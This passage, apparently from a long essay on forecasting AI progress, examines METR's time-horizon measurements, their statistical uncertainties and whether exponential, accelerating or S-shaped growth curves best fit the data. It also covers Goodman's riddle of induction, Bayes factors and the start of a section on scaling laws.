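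Naam tried to measure the difference by dividing a benchmark-based estimate of a model's horizon by the company's internal horizon for the same model. At 80% success, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also divided the estimated frontier horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, by the internal horizons and got ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The larger ratios partly reflect differences between models, so 33 and 41 are the fairer figures.

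Neither side of the comparison is measured directly. On the benchmark side, Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's time horizons, but the two don't change at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the index and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure. The conversion could therefore be quite inaccurate, especially for the longest horizons, which METR has trouble measuring.

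Naam considers OpenAI's disclosures the standard for other companies, and they are detailed enough to show how OpenAI's workplace figures differ from METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded, and the length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would take. Kwa and colleagues at METR timed human experts instead. OpenAI also counts only tasks whose outcome the classifier can determine, and its researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the code, they will be shorter than the time newcomers would take on the same work, which would make the internal horizon look too short.

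The November figures, which use an updated method, allow a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes. The last two rows below come from drawing an S-shaped curve, of the kind METR uses, through each month's two success rates:

| Unaided success at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
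| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his internal figure for OpenAI is plausible. A curve through two points is crude, particularly at 80%, which is far above the success rate at either point. Even so, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run pace, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew (last two rows). Naam's evidence that the gap is widening at OpenAI also uses the 80% threshold. Agents at OpenAI may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

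Changes in what people delegate could also account for some of this, as OpenAI cautioned. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had delegated at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also began delegating harder tasks of every length, the success rates would understate how much the agents improved.

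Unaided success is also a strict standard. OpenAI reported an unaided success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have completed some of that 75% with help. OpenAI had reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

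Some tasks in a research laboratory may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his essay. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks are impossible, the October curve for the remaining tasks gives an 80% horizon of about half an hour, which would cut a 33-fold gap to about 16-fold. If 30% are impossible, the horizon is about an hour and a quarter and the gap is about 7-fold. Benchmark designers usually remove impossible tasks, so some correction is reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it should be.

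The two quantities are therefore not comparable enough to use 33 as a conversion factor, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The choice of factor matters for the running claim because, at METR's long-run pace, a 7-fold gap would put month-long projects in late 2029, just before the deadline, instead of early 2031 as a 33-fold gap would. The rewritten claim also requires success on only half of the projects, so a comparison at 50% success would be more relevant. On the October curve, the workplace horizon at 50% is about eight times the horizon at 80%. If the ratio between the benchmark's 50% and 80% horizons is smaller than that, the gap at 50% is smaller than the one Naam reports.

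## Measuring a trend in ability

METR could make mistakes at several points in estimating a time horizon. Some would multiply every horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate, while others would change the growth rate too.

### How METR estimates a horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Drew Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR assigned each task a human completion time. METR typically had about four timed attempts by professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours, for example, is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded.

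Each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Alexander Barry gives the formula in a research note for METR. In terms of odds, it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 0.5. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

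t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

At 80% success, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve predicts a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task, 30% on a 48-hour task and 17% on a task that takes a working month. The last two figures are extrapolations, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

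METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as three. The confidence interval comes from a procedure called a bootstrap. A computer draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within them and attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

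Finally, METR plots the logarithms of leading models' horizons against their release dates and draws the best straight line through them:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

With dates in years, b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line, and the exponential growth is a finding. However, Jonas Moss found in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that curves that lead to very different forecasts fit the same points equally well.

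### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues' original doubling time of about seven months came from 170 tasks. They also suggested that the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but from only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR compared the doubling times from the two versions:

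| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days |

The long-run pace hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Most of that drop probably came from the new tasks rather than new models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions. On a logarithmic scale, their horizons rose 1.206 times as steeply under version 1.1 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A model with four times another's horizon on the old version would have about 5.3 times its horizon on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137, which accounts for most of the drop.

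Version 1.1 is probably the better measure because it has more long tasks. If so, the old version made recent progress look too slow. But the comparison covers only seven systems. Costa calculates that a comparison this small has a good chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 110 days. If "about a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, these models are two doublings away from a working month, compared with nearly four for Opus 4.6.

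However, the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. Barry found that 80% of METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If the estimators tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, both the 40-hour figure and the recent pace are too high.

### Tasks that a program can't grade

Developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. The November update therefore includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments.

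In another task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff did not find the tests useful. According to Faisal, every model was "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, whereas METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. There are also few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

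Automatic tests can check much of the finished software in a month-long project, but someone has to choose a design weeks before any test could show that it was bad. A forecaster who thinks such choices usually decide whether a project succeeds should rely less on the 3.6-month figure and more on the judgement tasks.

### Why the intervals widen near the ceiling

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is more than four times the estimate, whereas earlier intervals typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. Kwa, a main author of the original paper, writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

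To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. A model near the top of the suite consistently fails very few tasks, and the upper end of its curve depends on those few. Cotra counted 19 long software tasks, for example, and Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least once. When a bootstrap sample leaves out most of the hard tasks, the fitted horizon rises sharply, and the suite has no 100-hour tasks to limit it. Leaving out successes has less effect because many shorter tasks remain.

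Near the ceiling, the estimate also becomes sensitive to choices that should hardly matter. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR had also mistakenly made all its curves slightly too shallow, and correcting this in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

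Barry then left out the 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination would also produce a drop like this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks about optimization, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon, which seems right.

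Errors in the human times probably inflate the highest horizons. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose recorded times are too long. His rough correction lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though he thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the reasonable changes he tried also lowered recent 50% horizons, but the results generally stayed within METR's wide intervals.

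### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, shared by all the AI systems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, and f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's assumption holds only if f is a straight line. The estimated f is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. On task families left out of the fitting, the model's estimates were better than those of the METR-style version used for comparison on all 12 measures of accuracy.

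The correction mainly changes the horizons of systems from the GPT-4 era, but for the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide. Once rescaled, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real ability at these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

The larger worry for the running claim is the shape of f beyond 30 hours, where these data have no tasks. If month-long projects are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month after very little progress. If f is unusually steep there, the same jump could take much longer than two doublings at the current pace.

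### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

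The algebra explains the contrast. If every human time is too long by a factor k, so is every horizon, and

log₂(k × h) = log₂ k + log₂ h

The line moves up by log₂ k, but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about eight months at the long-run pace, or about four months at the pace reported in November.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, and this halved the recorded times of the longest tasks but left one-minute tasks unchanged, the 9.5 recorded doublings between a horizon of one minute and one of 12 hours would really have been 10.5, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter. If the error had arisen entirely within the last three recorded doublings,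 the true doubling time for that period would be 25% shorter. Kwa reports a related warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

Applying the method to tasks from outside METR helps check the trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 problems from an online collection of computational mathematics and took the human time for each from its five fastest human solutions. On these problems, the strongest systems in April 2026 had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the frontier horizon had been doubling about every 75 days.

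This supports rapid growth beyond METR's suite, though it covers a short period. A horizon is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of task and the people who set the times. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years at best, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Researchers can connect them through models that took more than one. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one, then B's two results make it possible to compare A with C. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores and this formula:

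score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a positive number and divide every α by it. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

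On this scale, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly in a straight line. The fit uses neither release dates nor human working times, so errors in METR's timings can't have produced this result. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's horizons:

h in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a C of 1.60, and 108 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which has a C of 2.51. METR's estimates are about 4 and 110 minutes, though the formula may have been fitted partly to models like these. If C grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months (the paper's main text says about five). The interval for growth in C implies a doubling time of 3.4 to 5 months.

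The conversion is much weaker evidence about a single model, because an error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by 45%. The ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a factor of two in horizon. A single number also leaves out specialization. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a conversion from general capability would underestimate such models' performance on software. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the continuously updated version of this scale that Naam converted into horizons.

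### How much of the record is independent

A trend over time doesn't show what caused the growth. To test whether horizons rise with training compute, a forecaster needs systems for which both are known. Costa audited 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026 and found only seven such systems. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The seven are therefore a poor guide to the newest closed models, whose developers have stopped disclosing training compute.

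Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR. He calculated that the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources. His record is a sample, so other selections would give other figures, but the concentration limits how much support the results can provide together. If they all depend on the same wrong figures for how long tasks take people, many results could provide little more support than one.

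### Why the rate is better supported than the level

A rate of growth can be well supported even if every measurement behind it is imprecise, because the predictions of different rates keep moving apart while the measurement error need not grow. Suppose two forecasters agree on today's horizon, but one expects horizons to double every 197 days and the other every 110 days. After a year, the first expects the horizon to be 3.6 times as long, and the second expects 10 times. If a measurement with an interval as wide as Opus 4.5's exactly matches the second prediction, it favors the faster pace by only about 4 to 1, assuming a normal error on the logarithmic scale. After two years, the predictions are 13 and 100 times, and an equally imprecise measurement that matches the second favors the faster pace by more than 200 to 1.

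This is why results from models released since 2019 support a long-run pace of nearly two doublings a year much better than they support a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The faster recent pace has less support because it covers fewer years and depends more on long tasks whose lengths METR had to estimate. A forecaster could reasonably use a doubling time of 110 to 197 days and a margin of at least a factor of two either way on the current horizon, and name the version of the task suite used. Even if the horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the projected date for models to complete month-long projects would change by only about a year at the faster pace and 1.8 years at the slower, provided that the pace continued.

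## Choosing between curves that fit the past equally well

Past horizons are not enough to show that the pace will continue, because curves that pass through the same points can diverge widely afterward. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that every inference from the past to the future has this problem, including inferences that nobody doubts.

### Goodman's new riddle of induction

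Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that something is missing from this reasoning. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2027, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If these observations support "all emeralds are green", then by the same reasoning they support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined in 2027 will be blue.

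Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because it mentions a date and "green" doesn't, since which word needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue", but with green and blue swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2027, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word that mentions a date. Goodman's solution was to trust the words that people have used in many earlier predictions. This doesn't help much with time horizons, which METR introduced only in 2025.

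An AI version of "all emeralds are grue" is the hypothesis that horizons double every seven months until the end of 2026 and then stop growing. As with the hypothesis that growth will stop in 2028, no measurement made before the stop can count against it, so a forecaster who dismisses it is relying on her prior.

The choice of scale raises the same problem in a less contrived way. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Growth is speeding up on a chart of hours but steady on a chart of their logarithms. A forecaster who expects the last step to repeat would predict 12 hours for the next model from the first chart and 16 from the second. If she took the logarithm twice, starting from minutes, she would predict about 17.5. Another complication is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose ability rose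 steadily would pass through that range quickly, so its progress would seem to speed up.

### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, uses an item-response model, a tool that educational testers have used since the 1960s to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get. The standard formula is:

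ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

Here p is the chance that an AI completes a task, θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Moss makes the average difficulty of a task depend on the logarithm of the human time t, and lets each task deviate from that average:

b = c + k × ln t + the task's own deviation

On a task of average difficulty, the AI has an even chance of success when θ equals b. The 50% horizon h therefore satisfies ln h = (θ − c)/k, so if ability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. METR estimates each horizon first and then fits a trend to them, whereas Moss estimates all the parameters together, with ability following a chosen curve over release dates.

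Moss tried four such curves: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss scored each model on how well it predicted an observation when fitted to the others, and the four scores differed by at most about 6 points. The scores are logarithms, so 6 points would be a ratio of about 400 to 1 if they were ordinary likelihoods. They can't be read that way, because filling in a missing result among its neighbors differs from predicting next year's, and the total covers many attempts at related tasks. Still, "equally well" is a slight overstatement. When Moss added METR's older data, the gap fell to about 3 points, though no smooth curve fit well around a kink near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

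The forecasts differ much more than the scores:

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
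| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

A "month" here seems to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so it doubles about eight times in the 34 months from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 to September 2028. Counting back from 730 hours gives a horizon of about three hours in November 2025, reasonably close to METR's figure for Opus 4.5. Counting back from a working month of 167 hours gives 42 minutes, which is far too short. The straight line would therefore reach a working month around December 2027, about nine months before the date in the table.

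All three growing curves reach a one-month horizon, by either definition of a month, before the end of 2029, even at the late end of their intervals. The chance of reaching it by then is therefore roughly one minus the probability of the S-curve. A forecaster who gives the S-curve 10% gets about 90%, and one who gives it 50% gets about 50%. The four curves predict the data about equally well, so the data barely move either forecaster from her prior.

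Moss found an extreme case of this with a fifth curve, on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior. The data do rule some things out. The power law was free to bend downward, but the fit did not support slower-than-exponential growth. However, Moss treats the human times as known exactly, so all the intervals are too narrow.

At 80% success, the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length also matters. An AI may have an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task but a lower average success rate over all one-hour tasks, because the hardest ones pull the average down. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random. A statistician who works with METR also based the horizon on the average over all tasks, but got 80% horizons about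 twice METR's published ones. He suspected that Moss's model counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If he is right, 0.8 minutes is much too low. Either way, the dispute is mainly about the level of the curve. Using random rather than typical tasks delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 months on the quadratic and 20 months on the straight line.

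### An S-curve whose turning point had passed

Some researchers think the S-curve deserves much more weight. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The ceiling is γ. Growth in hours is fastest at the turning point, where σ is one half, and slows after that. The best fit put the turning point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues at METR had also tried an S-curve, but their fit put the turning point far in the future.

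The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes favors the S-curve, which was fitted to minimize squared errors in minutes, while the exponential was fitted to minimize squared errors in logarithms. Suppose one curve predicts 4 seconds for a model whose horizon is 2 seconds, and another predicts 120 minutes for a model whose horizon is 137 minutes. The first squared error is 27 times the second in logarithms, but the second is 260,000 times the first in minutes. Fitting GPT-2 makes METR's exponential less accurate on the newest models, and those errors dominate a score in minutes.

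The researchers also measured the errors in-sample, on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, and an extra parameter usually reduces in-sample errors whether or not the curve is right. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their other model is more interesting because it offers a reason for a slowdown. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason step by step:

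h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base ability was leveling off, so two temporary periods of growth looked like one steady exponential. Continued growth would then require another breakthrough of similar size.

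Much of the model's behavior comes from multiplying its terms. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a second technology can keep the total growing while the first stalls. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last turning point. The growth rate of that simplified product can only fall, but growth in the full model can also speed up, as it did in METR's record around 2024, because the reasoning term multiplies the total by more and more as that term grows.

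The paper says it does not offer a rigorous forecast, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. It aims to show that forecasts of such growth are fragile. It also asks researchers to check, as new data arrive, which models predicted better.

### Testing it on later models

We can estimate the first S-curve's ceiling from the horizons measured on either side of its turning point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, the turning point. The S-curve's typical error is 5 minutes, so it should pass close to that figure. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours.

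METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling, but its interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the whole interval that Cotra reports, 5.3 to 66 hours, is above the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives "at least 16 hours" (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, although only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Faisal reports that by November 2026 the best models were completing tasks of about a working week.

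Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a competing curve and a noise model. The competing curve is an exponential that starts from the same 1 hour 43 minutes and runs for 16 months, to October 2026. It reaches about 23 hours at METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and about 9 hours at the long-run doubling time of 207 days. In the noise model, errors are normally distributed when measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of measurements are within a factor of two of the true value.

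A measured horizon of 40 hours is then 3.54 doublings above the S-curve's ceiling and 0.83 above the faster exponential, and the likelihood ratio is:

e^((3.54² − 0.83²)/2) ≈ 370

The last column of this table adds an independent error of a factor of 2.3, the amount by which ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons:

| Rival to the S-curve | Predicted horizon | Ratio against the S-curve | Ratio with the extra error |
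|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 131 days | 23 hours | 370 | 11 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 9 hours | 48 | 5 |

The last column is probably too favorable to the S-curve. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, the ceiling would be wrong by that factor too, and the comparison wouldn't change. For the S-curve to be right, the error would have to inflate the newest horizons about twelvefold without affecting those of 2025. The forecaster shouldn't multiply in separate ratios for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, since those results share tasks and human times, but she doesn't need to do so to conclude that the simple S-curve with its turning point in June 2025 is wrong.

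A measurement of 40 hours would be weaker evidence against the two-part model. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. At the long-run pace, that implies a horizon of around six hours at the turning point for reasoning. Reasoning could at most double that, so the ceiling would be about 12 hours if base ability had nearly stopped growing. Under the first noise model, a 40-hour measurement favors the faster exponential over this ceiling by only about 3 to 1.

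S-curves with higher ceilings are even harder to distinguish from exponentials. An S-curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling is below its initial exponential by the same fraction, because σ(x) = e^x × (1 − σ(x)). If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, a 40-hour horizon is 4% below the exponential, and no test of AI ability is that precise. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the same horizon is 40% below, which is still less than one doubling and so within ordinary measurement error. Yet a curve with a 100-hour ceiling never reaches a horizon of one working month.

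METR rejects S-curve fits for the same algebraic reason. Early in the curve, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, so there is good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, including one in the distant future. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, which is evidence against low ceilings but hardly any evidence against one several doublings away.

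### What Bayes factors penalize

Many scientists would break a tie between curves by choosing the simplest. Bayesian statistics can justify some of this preference. To compare two families of curves, a statistician calculates the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio between the families. The likelihood of a family M with one adjustable number c is an average over every value c might take, weighted by its prior:

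P(E | M) = ∫ P(E | c, M) × P(c | M) dc

A flexible family of curves can fit almost any record, but it spreads its probability over all the records it could have fitted. If most values of c predict the data badly, they lower the family's average likelihood, even when the best value fits very well.

For example, suppose steady growth fixes c at zero, while accelerating growth lets the number of doublings per year rise by c each year. The data suggest that c is 1, with a standard error of 0.5. The best accelerating curve then fits better than steady growth by e², or 7.4 to 1. Now give every value of c in some range the same prior probability:

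| Range allowed for c | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4.4 to 1 for acceleration |
| 0 to 10 | 1.1 to 1 for steady growth |
| 0 to 50 | 5.5 to 1 for steady growth |

The data are the same in every row, and the best estimate of c is nearly the same for someone who already believes in acceleration. Only the result of comparing the families changes. More data would eventually outweigh a badly chosen range, but a forecaster with a dozen or two leading models has little data. If she treats every ceiling for an S-curve from zero to infinity as equally likely, the Bayes factor is undefined, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range.

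She can choose a better range by asking what growth each one implies. A value of 50 would mean that the rate rises from 2 doublings per year to 52 within a single year, which nobody expects, so the last row is a poor test of acceleration. A range of 0 to 2 is easier to defend, but she will have to defend it with what she knows about AI development, not with the mathematics.

Bayes factors also don't solve Goodman's riddle. A curve that doubles until the end of 2026 and then stops makes the same predictions about the past as steady doubling, so the record supports both equally. Bayes factors penalize a flexible hypothesis only for spreading probability over past records that didn't occur, which this curve doesn't do. The forecaster needs some other reason to doubt a sudden stop.

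### What licenses an extrapolation

Norton would look for that reason in facts about the subject, as he did with Curie's radium crystals. He calls this approach the material theory of induction. Emeralds are green mainly because of traces of chromium in the crystal, and the color chromium produces doesn't depend on when someone first looks at the emerald. That fact favors "green" over "grue", whichever word a language treats as basic.

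Critics reply that we know about chromium only through earlier inductions, which need facts of their own, and so on without end. Norton answers that inductive support doesn't need a bottom layer, and compares the facts of a mature science to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up. This is a reasonable answer for mineralogy, but the science of AI capabilities has fewer established facts to support one another.

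*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether horizons can be extrapolated at all. It points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three fifths as hard. It compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. Commenters replied that a trend can be reliable before anyone can explain it, and the essay accepts that odd proxies sometimes predict well. One commenter put the evidence that the approach works outside software at perhaps 2 to 1. The objection applies most strongly to claims about AI taking over the world or inventing new science, and less to the running claim, which concerns software.

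The useful facts for that claim are about what drives the growth, such as reinforcement learning and spending on compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It had not happened by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was still close to the 3.5 months the essay gave for 2024 and 2025. However, the predicted period had another year left.

AI's contribution to its own development could instead make progress accelerate. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If better models speed up work on their successors, forecasters have a reason to give accelerating curves more weight, regardless of how well those curves fit past data. However, Anthropic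 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The further a forecaster extrapolates, the more she needs to know about what drives the trend. From a horizon of 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away, so whatever drives the trend would have to last another seven or eight months at the recent pace, or 14 months at the long-run pace. A horizon of 125 working years is more than 12 doublings away, so the same drivers, or new ones as strong, would have to last nearly four years even at the recent pace.

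## Using scaling laws as evidence

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, but the passing of time doesn't make models better. A scaling law relates a model's error to things its developers control, such as its size and its training data. A forecaster can therefore use one to estimate how the error would change if developers spent more or less.

### What the formula predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure the model's error. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens in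 a test text. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

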